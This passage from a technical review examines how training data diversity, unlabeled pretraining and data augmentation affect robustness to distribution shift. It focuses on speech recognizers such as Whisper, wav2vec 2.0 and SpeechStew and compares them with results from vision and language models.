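Narayanan and colleagues at Google pooled 162,000 hours of English speech, about 117,000 of them from YouTube and the rest from voice search, dictation, smart speakers and call centers. They tested three kinds of augmentation. The first simulated a room with the speaker 1 to 10 meters from the microphone and up to four sources of noise. The second reduced half of the recordings to the telephone sampling rate, and the third compressed recordings with MP3 and similar codecs.

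The table shows WERs for recognizers trained on a smaller collection of about 35,000 hours, mostly voice search and dictation, and on the full collection, each with and without simulated noise. All four recognizers used the sampling-rate step.

| Test recordings | 35,000 hours | 35,000 hours plus noise | 162,000 hours | 162,000 hours plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
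| Voice search with noise | 17.7 | 12.3 | 15.6 | 13.9 |
| Dictation | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Dictation with noise | 30.6 | 12.3 | 24.5 | 15.5 |
| Telephone conversations (absent from training) | 31.4 | not reported | 20.9 | 22.3 |

Training on more than four times as much data cut the word error rate on noisy dictation by 6.1 points, while adding simulated noise to the smaller collection cut it by 18.3 points. The test favors augmentation because the same simulator produced the noisy test recordings and the training noise, though with different noise clips. Aluguvelly's emoji and filler tests favored augmentation in the same way.

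The last row is the only one that tests a natural shift to a new kind of speech, and the result there is reversed. More varied data cut the WER by a third, but simulated noise raised it by 1.4 points and simulated codecs raised it to 22.8. Narayanan and colleagues think the model struggled to learn to ignore so many kinds of variation at once.

The pooled model also needed little data to adapt. After fine-tuning on 10 hours of telephone conversations, its WER on them was 13.2%, slightly better than the 13.5% of a model trained from scratch on 700 hours. The smaller model's WER was 16.3% after fine-tuning on the same 10 hours.

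Most researchers can't use Google's private recordings, but Chan, Park and colleagues (2021) showed in *SpeechStew* that mixing public datasets works too. They trained one network on seven of them, about 5,100 hours in all, using SpecAugment, which masks random bands of frequency and stretches of time in the spectrogram. Compared with training the same network on one dataset at a time, training on the mixture lowered the WER from 26.1% to 9.0% on meetings recorded with headsets and from 40.5% to 21.7% on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. On clean audiobooks, which already had 960 hours of their own, the WER barely changed (2.1% to 2.0%).

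All of those test sets match a dataset in the mixture, so they are in-distribution. Chan and colleagues tested a new domain with CHiME-6, a set of dinner-party recordings made with distant microphones. The same network had a WER of 57.2% without any training on CHiME-6 and 40.6% after fine-tuning on its 40 hours. It had a WER of 66.7% when trained on those 40 hours alone. All of these models used SpecAugment, so the study shows the benefit of mixing data but not of masking.

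### Pretraining on audio without transcripts

Transcribed audio is expensive, but unlabeled audio is easy to collect. wav2vec 2.0, a speech counterpart of BERT, pretrains on recordings alone. It divides the audio into pieces of about 25 milliseconds, hides some of them, and learns to pick each hidden piece from a list that also contains 100 wrong ones. Developers then fine-tune it on transcribed speech.

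In *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021) varied the source of the audio at each stage. In one experiment, they fine-tuned on only 10 hours of transcribed speech and tested on telephone conversations.

| Unlabeled audio for pretraining | Transcribed audio for fine-tuning | WER on telephone conversations |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks and audiobooks | Audiobooks | 28.9 |
| TED talks, audiobooks and telephone calls | Audiobooks | 16.9 |
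| TED talks, audiobooks and telephone calls | Telephone calls | 10.8 |

Adding unlabeled telephone audio closed 12.0 of the 18.1 points between the first row and the last, or 66%. Hsu and colleagues report that, with larger models and more labeled data, pretraining closed 66% to 73% of the gap. The baseline in that comparison had no pretraining, so these figures include any gain that pretraining on other audio would have produced. The smaller experiment suggests that most of this gain came from the target-domain audio.

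This benefit is much larger than the one Sagawa and colleagues found from unlabeled text, probably because telephone calls differ from audiobooks far more than one set of product reviews differs from another. The amount of audio also mattered. When Hsu and colleagues started with 450 hours of TED talks and tested on audiobooks, adding 10 hours of unlabeled audiobooks lowered the WER only from 23.1% to 21.8%, while adding 960 hours lowered it to 13.2%. Adding the 960 hours in a later round of pretraining worked nearly as well (13.9%).

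Pretraining on varied audio helped even on domains missing from both pretraining and fine-tuning. A large model pretrained on audiobooks, telephone calls and crowdsourced recordings, then fine-tuned on audiobooks, had a WER of 5.4% on TED talks. A model trained on the same labeled audiobooks without pretraining had 9.4%, and the best published model trained on TED talks had 5.6%. These scores depend partly on text from the target domain, which Hsu and colleagues used to build the language model that chose among possible transcripts.

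### How OpenAI built Whisper

wav2vec 2.0 cannot transcribe anything until someone fine-tunes it, and fine-tuning on one dataset can teach a model the peculiarities of that dataset. For this reason, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained a recognizer called Whisper directly on transcribed audio. They accepted imperfect transcripts in order to get far more of them.

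They prepared the data as follows:

1. Collect audio that appears on the internet with a transcript.
2. Remove transcripts that another recognizer probably wrote, such as those entirely in capitals or without a single comma.
3. Detect the spoken language and discard pairs in which the transcript is in a different one. If the transcript is in English, keep the pair as an example of translation.
4. Remove near-duplicate transcripts and cut the audio into 30-second segments, including some without speech.
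5. Train a first model, look for large sources on which it makes many errors, and inspect them by hand. This exposed transcripts that were incomplete, out of step with the audio or machine-made.
6. Remove transcripts that overlap with the test set of TED talks.

About 680,000 hours remained, of which 117,000 were transcribed speech in languages other than English and 125,000 were translation into English. Some mislabeled audio still got through the filters. Most of the 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh speech translated into English were actually English speech with English captions, which the language detector had mistaken for Welsh.

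The model is a standard encoder-decoder transformer. The encoder processes the spectrogram of a 30-second segment, and the decoder generates the transcript one token at a time from the encoder's output and the text so far. Radford and colleagues trained five sizes, from 39 million to 1.55 billion parameters, for two to three passes over the data. They relied on the diversity of the recordings instead of augmentation, but later trained a second version of the largest model, Large V2, with augmentation.

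### Whisper against recognizers trained on audiobooks

LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, has long been the standard test for English recognizers. WER does not fit the usual formula for effective robustness, so Radford and colleagues compared models with the same LibriSpeech score. Whisper Large V2 and a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained and fine-tuned on LibriSpeech both had a WER of 2.7% on that test. Radford and colleagues compared the two on 13 other test sets, without fine-tuning Whisper on any of them. The table shows some of these sets and adds two more models, the first Whisper Large and a recognizer that NVIDIA trained on a mixture of labeled datasets similar to SpeechStew's.

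| Test set | wav2vec 2.0, LibriSpeech only | NVIDIA Conformer, mixed datasets | Whisper Large, no augmentation | Whisper Large V2, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| TED talks | 10.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Crowdsourced recordings of single sentences (Common Voice) | 29.9 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Telephone calls (CallHome) | 34.8 | 11.3 | 15.8 | 17.6 |
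| Interviews in African American English (CORAAL) | 35.6 | 13.5 | 19.4 | 16.2 |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 37.0 | 15.9 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6 | 39.9 | 36.9 | 36.4 |
| Average of all 13 sets other than clean audiobooks | 29.3 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 12.8 |

Whisper Large V2 made 55.2% fewer errors than the LibriSpeech model, averaged over the 13 sets. Matching the models on LibriSpeech somewhat overstates Whisper's robustness, because LibriSpeech is in-distribution for wav2vec 2.0 but not for Whisper, and Shi and colleagues found that effective robustness comes out too high in such cases. But the raw scores support the same conclusion. The best of the LibriSpeech-trained models, a version of wav2vec 2.0 with 60,000 hours of extra unlabeled audiobooks, had a WER of 1.8% on LibriSpeech but averaged 23.0% on the other sets.

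The NVIDIA model, however, was trained on only a few thousand hours of carefully labeled speech from many sources, and it did slightly better on average than Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours from the web. The NVIDIA model's training mixture probably included several of the test domains, which gave it an advantage on those. SpeechStew's mixture lacks both Fleurs and CORAAL. On Fleurs, a set of read sentences, the NVIDIA model's WER was 8.2% and Whisper's was 4.4%, but on CORAAL the NVIDIA model did better. Whisper's advantage over the LibriSpeech models therefore seems to come largely from training on many kinds of speech, and web data is one way to get that variety.

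Radford and colleagues standardized the text before scoring every model, so that "you're" and "you are" would count as the same. They wrote the standardizing rules while developing Whisper, and on three datasets, including CallHome, these rules lowered Whisper's WER noticeably more than an independent set did. Some of Whisper's lead on those datasets may therefore come from the scoring rules.

### What more hours added

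To measure the effect of dataset size, Radford and colleagues trained the 769-million-parameter Whisper model on subsets of the collection. The English column averages results over 12 test sets, and the other averages results over many languages.

| Hours of training audio | WER, English | WER, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 |
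| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 |

Most of the gain in English came from the first 2% of the data, and the last twelvefold increase lowered the WER by only one point. Radford and colleagues suggest that either English recognition was approaching human accuracy or the models were too small and trained too briefly to use all the data. On 25 varied recordings, professional transcribers were only a fraction of a point better than Whisper, which fits the first explanation.

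The subsets presumably contained the same mix of sources as the full collection, so this experiment varies the amount of data but not its diversity. It suggests that English speech from the web is useful in amounts well below hundreds of thousands of hours.

In other languages, data was still scarce. Across the languages in Fleurs, the amount of training audio explained 83% of the variation in WER, with both on a logarithmic scale. The WER halved with each sixteenfold increase in hours, which corresponds to

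WER ≈ c × hours^(−1/4)

where c is a constant. By this estimate, a language with 1,000 hours and a WER of 40% would need 16,000 hours to reach 20%. Most languages in the collection had fewer than 1,000.

### The test under added noise

Radford and colleagues also added noise to the clean LibriSpeech test recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other models, all trained at least partly on LibriSpeech. They used either white noise, a steady hiss, or the noise of a crowded pub. They set its level by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

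ratio = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

At 40 dB the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise, at 10 dB it has 10 times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal.

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, many of the specialized models did better than Whisper, and two NVIDIA models trained on mixed datasets did best. As the noise grew, the other models degraded faster than Whisper, and all 14 did worse than Whisper when the signal-to-noise ratio in pub noise fell below 10 dB. A model fine-tuned only on LibriSpeech was among the best under light noise but degraded even faster than the NVIDIA models.

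A specialized model is the better choice for a company that transcribes clean recordings of one kind, but Whisper would be safer for calls from a noisy street. Whisper's varied training data gave it more protection than the other models got from their training. Simulated noise might still have helped, but Radford and colleagues did not train a version of Whisper on it.

### Whether data replaced augmentation

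Radford and colleagues trained the first Whisper models without augmentation because a model that makes only two or three passes over its data has little chance to memorize it. For Large V2, they trained 2.5 times longer and, to limit memorization, added SpecAugment, randomly skipped layers of the network, and varied how words split into tokens. Most of the results in their paper, including the 55.2% reduction in errors, come from Large V2, so Whisper's headline results do not prove that a recognizer needs no augmentation.

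In English, though, the two versions of the Large model are nearly equal, averaging 12.9% and 12.8% on the 13 sets (see the table above). The biggest English gain was on CORAAL, where the WER fell from 19.4% to 16.2%. With beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts before choosing one, it fell only from 15.1% to 14.2%. Part of the gain without beam search may therefore come from fewer runaway transcripts rather than better recognition of the dialect.

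Most other languages improved more. The first three rows below come from audiobooks and the last two from Common Voice.

| Language | Whisper Large, no augmentation | Whisper Large V2, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Polish | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Portuguese | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Danish | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| Welsh | 40.3 | 34.2 |

Longer training may explain some or all of these gains, since Radford and colleagues made all their changes at once. But the pattern is consistent with masking helping most when data is limited. Longpre and colleagues similarly found that text augmentation helped BERT most when it had few labeled examples. Varied data therefore made masking almost unnecessary for English, but probably only reduced the need for it in languages with less data.

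Masking is also just one kind of augmentation. Neither version of Whisper trained on simulated noise, and the Google experiments showed that simulated noise could help a great deal even when a model trained on 162,000 hours of speech.

### Robustness of newer recognizers

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, tested Whisper and later recognizers on 114 kinds of difficulty, some in real recordings and some simulated. For each kind, they divided the increase in WER over clean speech by an estimate of how badly the sound had deteriorated. In the table, the first column of figures gives WER on clean speech and the others give this adjusted increase, so lower is better in every column. The last column averages every kind of difficulty except deliberate attacks. Parakeet and Canary are NVIDIA models.

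| Model | Clean WER | Accents | Background noise | Echo and room effects | Distant microphone, meetings and parties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large V2 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 40.9 | 13.0 |
| Whisper Medium | 7.9 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 41.8 | 15.4 |
| Whisper Base | 9.6 | 30.1 | 8.7 | 17.9 | 63.9 | 33.6 |
| Parakeet, 1.1 billion parameters | 5.9 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
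| Canary, 1 billion parameters | 6.0 | 13.9 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 45.7 | 17.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, self-trained | 7.7 | 41.0 | 13.1 | 26.3 | 69.5 | 33.5 |

Whisper Medium was trained without augmentation, yet background noise hurt it less than any other model in the table. This is the strongest evidence that varied data can replace simulated noise. However, this test used signal-to-noise ratios of 10 to 40 dB, while the Google simulator went down to 0 dB, where simulated training noise should matter more.

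The amount of training audio does not fully explain the differences. Whisper Base and Whisper Medium were trained on the same collection, but Base has about a tenth as many parameters and its average is more than twice as high. The wav2vec 2.0 model was trained on 60,000 hours of unlabeled audiobook recordings and did poorly on accents and echo. Across all their models, Shah and colleagues found that robustness rose with model size and hardly at all with the amount of training data. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of data, because the models also differ in architecture and in the kind of audio they were trained on. But the result is consistent with Whisper's own scaling experiment, in which extra hours of the same material helped little for English.

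Shah and colleagues suspect that Whisper resists echo and special effects because its training audio included music, film soundtracks and recordings from many kinds of room. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not described its sources in enough detail for others to check this.

At the time of those tests, Canary led a public leaderboard and Whisper Large V2 was tenth, so good scores on ordinary recordings did not guarantee robustness. The leaderboard has since grown, and Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, compare 86 systems on 12 datasets by WER and speed, with separate tracks for long recordings and for several languages. Because it ranks finished systems, it cannot show how much each one owes to augmentation. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, concludes from Whisper that scale and diversity can substitute for carefully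 curated data and complex training objectives. It does not extend that claim to augmentation, and the evidence above would only partly support extending it.

### Where augmentation still pays

Training on simulated distortion helps most clearly when developers can predict strong noise or heavy compression. Besides the gains on noisy dictation, simulated codecs lowered the WER of the smaller Google model from 13.6% to 10.6% on heavily compressed MP3 voice searches.

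Distant microphones are the largest remaining problem, even for Whisper. On the same meetings, Large V2's WER more than doubled, from 16.9% with headsets to 36.4% with a single distant microphone. Simulating rooms during training targets this problem, but Narayanan and colleagues measured the benefit on simulated recordings, which may be easier to handle than a real meeting in which several people talk at once. SpeechStew had a WER of 21.7% on distant-microphone meetings after training on real recordings of that kind.

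A model fine-tuned on only a few dozen hours of audio may again memorize its training data. When Chan and colleagues fine-tuned SpeechStew on the 40 hours of CHiME-6, they kept masking, adjusted its strength for that dataset, and stopped after a few thousand steps, compared with 60,000 for the model trained from scratch. Both models used masking, so SpeechStew's earlier training clearly accounts for most of its advantage. Masking may still have helped, but they did not report a run without it.

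The case for augmentation is weaker for underrepresented speakers. Changing the speed of a recording or adding echo does not turn one accent into another, and masking cannot supply a dialect's vocabulary. Large V2 was trained with augmentation, but its WER on Common Voice was 5.6% for Spanish and 103.4% for Bengali. Radford and colleagues recommend collecting more audio in the rarer languages, and their estimate of the effect of data supports this. Shah and colleagues found no single pattern by gender, as the models tended to make more errors on women's speech in audiobooks and on men's speech in TED talks and meetings.

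### Invented transcripts

When a speech recognizer gets a word wrong, it usually substitutes a similar-sounding one. Whisper can also write fluent text unrelated to the audio, repeat a phrase over and over, or skip the first or last words of a segment. Radford and colleagues report that larger models made steadily fewer similar-sounding substitutions, while the other errors were much more persistent.

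The loose transcripts are one likely cause. Many transcripts on the web give the speaker's name, so early versions of Whisper learned to guess speakers' names, nearly always wrongly. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without names.

The decoder may be another cause of Whisper's invented text. It works like a language model that also receives audio, so it can continue a plausible sentence when the audio contains little information. Radford and colleagues suspect that the decoder also accounts for part of Whisper's robustness, because predicting likely words helps it transcribe unclear speech.

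Whisper's transcription procedure tries to catch these failures in long recordings:

1. Transcribe each 30-second segment, favoring the most probable text.
2. Check whether the average log-probability of the tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, or whether the text compresses to less than 1/2.4 of its size, a sign of repetition.
3. If either is true, try again with more randomness in the choice of tokens, up to five times.
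4. Treat the segment as silence if the model gives "no speech" a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability is also below −1.

Together with beam search and a few other rules, the retries lowered the average WER on seven sets of long recordings from 11.0% to 10.0%, but by themselves they made no measurable difference. WER is a poor measure of invented text because a few invented sentences barely change the average over hours of speech, and an invented dose in a medical transcript would count as a few extra words.

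Like Whisper, Canary adds words. Shah and colleagues found that its WER on accented Spanish was 205 points higher than its 3.2% on clean speech, which means that it wrote more extra words than the speakers said in total. They did not examine what the extra words were. A company could check for this in its own calls by comparing the length of each transcript with the length of the speech, and by running the recognizer on recordings of silence and hold music, for which any transcript is invented.

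## How far language follows the pattern found in vision

OpenAI trained both Whisper and CLIP on web data with loose labels (transcripts for audio, captions for images). By 2022 many vision researchers had concluded that broad training data protects a model from natural shift better than data augmentation does. Later work found that this holds for only some image shifts, and language follows the pattern only in part.

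### The case for data in image classification

Taori and colleagues provided the first large body of evidence. They tested 78 standard classifiers, 86 models that used methods meant to increase robustness, such as special data augmentation, and 30 models trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set. Few of the 86 rose above the trend line on natural shifts. Effective robustness to simulated noise, blur and weather was a poor guide to robustness on natural shifts, and its correlation with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 was only 0.24.

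Some models trained on more data rose slightly above the line. One that used 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2 instead of the expected 8.6, but another trained on the same images fell slightly below the line. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, which moved them down the line, lowering their accuracy without changing their effective robustness.

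CLIP made the case much stronger. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP loses about 6, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in five ways, any of which could have been the cause:

- It had 400 million training images.
- Those images came from a different source, the open web.
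- It learned from captions instead of class labels.
- At test time it chose between written descriptions.
- Its training objective was to match each image with its own caption.

Earlier experiments had already shown that training set size alone did not explain CLIP's robustness. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on these images with their text, as OpenAI trained CLIP, and another on the same images with class labels. Both models fell roughly on the usual trend line, so the text had added no robustness. However, the model trained on captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so this test covers accuracies far below CLIP's.

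Fang and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment on 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC. They trained a network on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned it with ordinary class labels, which they got by searching the captions for class names. This nearly matched CLIP-style training without any language model. They concluded that the variety of the image sources explains almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions matter because they let developers train on images that nobody has labeled, and loose transcripts played the same role for speech in Whisper's training.

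Shi and colleagues' later result with LAION suggests that the varied data may only have made more kinds of image familiar to models, without improving how they handle unfamiliar ones.

### Shifts that image augmentation can imitate

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the claim that augmentation does not help under natural shift. (Dan Hendrycks also led the comparison of transformers with older language models.) They tested three kinds of augmentation on ImageNet-R, which they created, and on new sets of photographs:

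- Style transfer repaints training photographs in the styles of artworks.
- AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as moving the image or reducing its range of colors.
- DeepAugment, their own method, passes each photograph through a network built to compress or sharpen images, after damaging that network's weights at random. The picture comes out distorted but recognizable.

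The table shows results for ResNet-50, a standard network, with each treatment. The first two columns give accuracy in percent, and the third gives a score out of 100.

| Treatment | Paintings, toys and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | Storefronts in France | Clothing, changed views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| Pretraining on ten times as many labeled images | 37.2 | not tested | 58.3 |
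| Style transfer | 41.5 | 40.7 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 41.1 | 44.6 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 42.2 | 40.9 | 56.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 46.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) instead | 41.3 | not tested | 57.1 |

On ImageNet-R, the two augmentations together raised accuracy by 10.7 points, while accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same objects barely changed (from 92.1% to 92.0%). Taori and colleagues analyzed the same models and put the gain in effective robustness at 11.2 points. Pretraining on more labeled photographs raised ImageNet-R accuracy by only 1.1 points.

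Pretraining on a billion Instagram images did far better, raising a larger network's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 42.5% to 75.8%. But ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only, while Instagram has many drawings and paintings. Hendrycks and colleagues could not inspect the Instagram images, so they could not say whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that model.

No augmentation helped much with the storefronts. Models trained on shops in the United States, Canada and Mexico had roughly double the error rate on French ones, whatever the treatment. On clothing, pretraining improved results by 3.2 points on both the shifted and in-distribution (ID) tests, so the gap between them did not change.

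Augmentation seems to help when the edits resemble the shift, which would explain these results. The three augmentations change texture and color, which also account for much of the difference between a painting and a photograph. None of them reproduces the differences between American and French shops.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, built a method around a similar principle. A mathematical operation called the Fourier transform separates an image into patterns of different frequencies, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The method keeps the phase, which carries most of the content, and mixes in the amplitude of an unlabeled image from the new domain:

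new amplitude = (1 − D) × original amplitude + D × amplitude from the new domain

D is larger for the frequencies to which the model's error is most sensitive. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 5.3% on four real-world datasets and describe the gains from generic augmentations as inconsistent. Their method needs images from the target domain, and the models they used were already pretrained.

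### Varying both in one experiment

Most of these studies vary either the pretraining or the augmentation. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) varied both, training 1,330 image models from seven pretrained starting points. In Waterbirds, one of its datasets, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, and models are scored on the combination of bird and background where they are least accurate. Another dataset contains satellite photographs from several world regions, and models are scored on the region where they are least accurate. A third tests models on tissue samples from a new hospital.

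| Dataset | Scores across seven pretrained models, with standard augmentation | Scores across three augmentations, averaged over the models |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.3 to 88.5 | 82.5 to 86.3 |
| Satellite photographs | 34.5 to 39.1 | 36.6 to 37.7 |
| Tissue samples | 85.5 to 93.9 | 90.6 to 91.1 |

The choice of pretrained model mattered more than the choice of augmentation on all three. The comparison slightly exaggerates this, because averages over seven models vary less than single models do. It also leaves out models with no augmentation. Liu and colleagues list results with and without augmentation for the older default networks. In those results, standard augmentation raised accuracy on tissue samples from 70.8% to 82.0% but left accuracy on satellite images at 34.8%.

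Increasing the pretraining set from 1.3 million to 14 million labeled images raised scores under standard augmentation by 2.2 to 12.2 points, for both network types on all three datasets. These are raw scores, so part of the gain may reflect better overall performance rather than greater robustness to distribution shift.

The 12.2 points came on Waterbirds, where the bias is in the labeled data and Cohen-Wang and colleagues' rule predicts little help from pretraining. But 240 of the 4,795 training images break the link between bird and background, and the researchers showed the models each combination of the two equally often. Pretrained language models learned in much the same way from rare counterexamples to word overlap.

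In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained over 85,000 models and found that pretraining and augmentation both gave large gains in many cases, but that the best method varied with the shift.

### What the pretraining data has to contain

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* that more varied pretraining images mostly don't make a fine-tuned model more robust, although they should if variety explains CLIP's robustness. They fine-tuned networks to recognize animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, then tested them on photographs from cameras in new places. Pretraining on ImageNet puts models on a higher trend line for this task, so the researchers changed the pretraining set and measured how the line moved.

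The number of pretraining images mattered most. Pretraining on 5,000 images gave about the same robustness as no pretraining, while 25,000 gave a clear gain. Merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 232 lowered robustness only slightly. Pretraining on objects worked as well as pretraining on animals, although the task involved only animals. With the total number of images fixed, neither more classes nor more variety within each class made a difference. Even CLIP, after fine-tuning on the wildlife photographs, showed the same relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy as models pretrained on ImageNet.

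This conflicts less with Fang and colleagues than it appears to. They tested CLIP models without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can erase differences between pretrained models. Ramanujan and colleagues also varied diversity mainly among natural photographs, not between photographs and drawings. The finding doesn't extend to every shift. On satellite photographs, for example, models with and without pretraining follow the same line.

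Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked whether models score well only because pretraining had already covered the test images. They used DomainBed, a set of benchmarks that train a model on several kinds of picture, such as sketches and product photographs, and test it on another kind. For each test image, they measured how closely a CLIP model, before any fine-tuning, matched the image to its correct label. They called images above a threshold "in-pretraining" and the rest "out-of-pretraining". The table gives accuracy averaged over five datasets.

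| Model | In-pretraining images | Out-of-pretraining images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 72.0 | 47.7 |
| Averaging weights during fine-tuning | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuning that includes the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 |

The out-of-pretraining images are harder for every model, including the one trained on the target domain. But CLIPood trails that model by 6.3 points on in-pretraining images and 18.7 points on out-of-pretraining images, so difficulty does not explain the whole difference. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly use what the model learned in pretraining and learn little new.

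Their labels are stronger than the method justifies, because they split the images by a score of how well the model had learned each one, not by searching the pretraining data. That score is close to a measure of whether CLIP was already right. They also searched 400 million pretraining images for each test image's nearest neighbor, and closeness to it predicted accuracy only weakly.

### What language shares with vision

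Language models also follow a trend line, but less reliably. On question answering, the line fits about as closely as it does for several image shifts, but on pairs of inference datasets, out-of-distribution (OOD) scores can fall and then rise as in-distribution scores improve. ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that the ResNet-50 network misclassified, is a similar case in vision. Weaker networks score near chance on it, and better ones gain at least 8 points for each additional point on ImageNet. In both fields, the straight line fails most clearly on tests that researchers chose for their difficulty.

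Broad data helps in both language and vision. In language, adding questions from other datasets improved OOD question answering more than editing words did, and removing general web pages from a pretraining corpus did the most harm. But the content of the data may matter more for text. Removing biomedical papers hurt performance on biomedical questions in particular, while wildlife classifiers did not need animals in their pretraining set. This is probably because a question can require a specific fact, whereas a network can learn edges and shapes from almost any photographs. However, the biomedical experiment measured raw scores, while the wildlife experiment measured effective robustness.

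Fine-tuning reduces robustness in both vision and language models. Across DomainBed, ordinary fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy from 71.5% to 65.5%, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini lost accuracy on difficult inference sets. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) report in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* that large pretraining sets do not always guarantee robustness after fine-tuning. Wildlife photographs are again an exception, since Ramanujan and colleagues saw no steady loss of effective robustness as fine-tuning continued.

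In both vision and language, an example's similarity to the pretraining data is a poor predictor of whether a model will get it right. Language models were no more likely to answer a question correctly when their pretraining corpus contained very similar text, and Teterwak and colleagues found much the same with images.

### Where language differs

Four differences could explain why augmentation has done less for text than for images. They do not all rest on equally good evidence.

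| Claimed difference | Support | Where speech falls |
|---|---|---|
| Image edits usually keep the label correct, and word edits often don't | Indirect, from separate studies | With images |
| Larger models helped more clearly in vision | Good for raw scores, weak for effective robustness | With images |
| Text corpora may already contain the target domain | Argument only, and it applies to web images too | With both |
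| Meaning and facts change with time | Measured in text, barely tested in images | Probably with text for vocabulary, untested |

Yuan and colleagues found that random word edits sharply lowered accuracy on natural language inference but slightly raised it on Amazon reviews. This fits the idea that edits break labels most often where a single word can decide the answer, although the study did not count the broken labels. For images, the claim that augmentation breaks labels rests mainly on looking at examples. Wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation for why word edits fail to improve robustness. In question answering, the edits left in-distribution scores unchanged, so they probably broke few labels, but they still did not help on new domains.

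The edits may have been unlike the shift, as they were for the French storefronts. Text augmentation worked better when it imitated the new text, as in the experiments that added emoji and fillers or rewrote kitchen reviews as reviews of another product. Photographs often differ in texture and blur, which are easy to imitate, while texts often differ in subject and vocabulary, which are hard to imitate without text from the new domain or a model trained on such text. No study has compared the two fields on matched shifts, so this explanation has not been tested directly, but it fits more of the results than label errors do.

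**Model size.** *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that larger training sets and larger models both significantly improved robustness in vision. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Vision Models on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports that training sets and models have to grow together. In the ImageNet-R table, the larger network gained 5.2 points, but on shifted text BERT Large was usually within about a point of BERT Base and sometimes worse.

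This contrast is much smaller after accounting for ID accuracy. The larger image network also improved on ordinary photographs, by 0.16 on the logit scale compared with 0.22 on ImageNet-R, so most of its ImageNet-R gain could be movement along the trend line. Fang and colleagues note that OpenAI found no effect of size on CLIP's effective robustness. Results from the early language tests were also mixed, with average gains from size only on sentiment.

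**Overlap with pretraining.** The usual OOD sets for text may not be new to a pretrained model, and the Instagram result shows that the same doubt applies to web images. Teterwak and colleagues also found that most clip art in one benchmark counted as in-pretraining. But vision has a widely used pretraining set, ImageNet, whose collectors left out a whole kind of material, and language has no equivalent. That makes ImageNet-R a cleaner test of pretraining than almost any available for text. This difference affects what researchers can measure and does not show that text models benefit more from overlap.

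Old labels become less useful at widely varying rates across text tasks, and the storefront data offers a rough comparison with images. Models trained on photographs from 2019 scored 72.8% on new photographs from that year, 71.7% on ones from 2018 and 72.3% on ones from 2017. Shops look much the same from one year to the next, and their names matter little to a model that classifies them by type of business. But this is one image task over two years, with test photographs older than the training ones, and labels for a task such as recognizing products or public figures might become outdated much faster.

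### Speech between the two

The audio in speech behaves like images, while the words behave like text. Adding noise to a recording, like blurring a photograph, keeps the label correct, and it helps a recognizer handle noisy speech. Wang and colleagues' frequency mixing also works on audio, and improved bird call recognition across habitats and microphones by 5.6%.

The benefit is limited in the same way as in images. Acoustic edits cannot imitate an unfamiliar dialect, just as image edits could not imitate the French storefronts. Simulated noise did not help with telephone conversations either.

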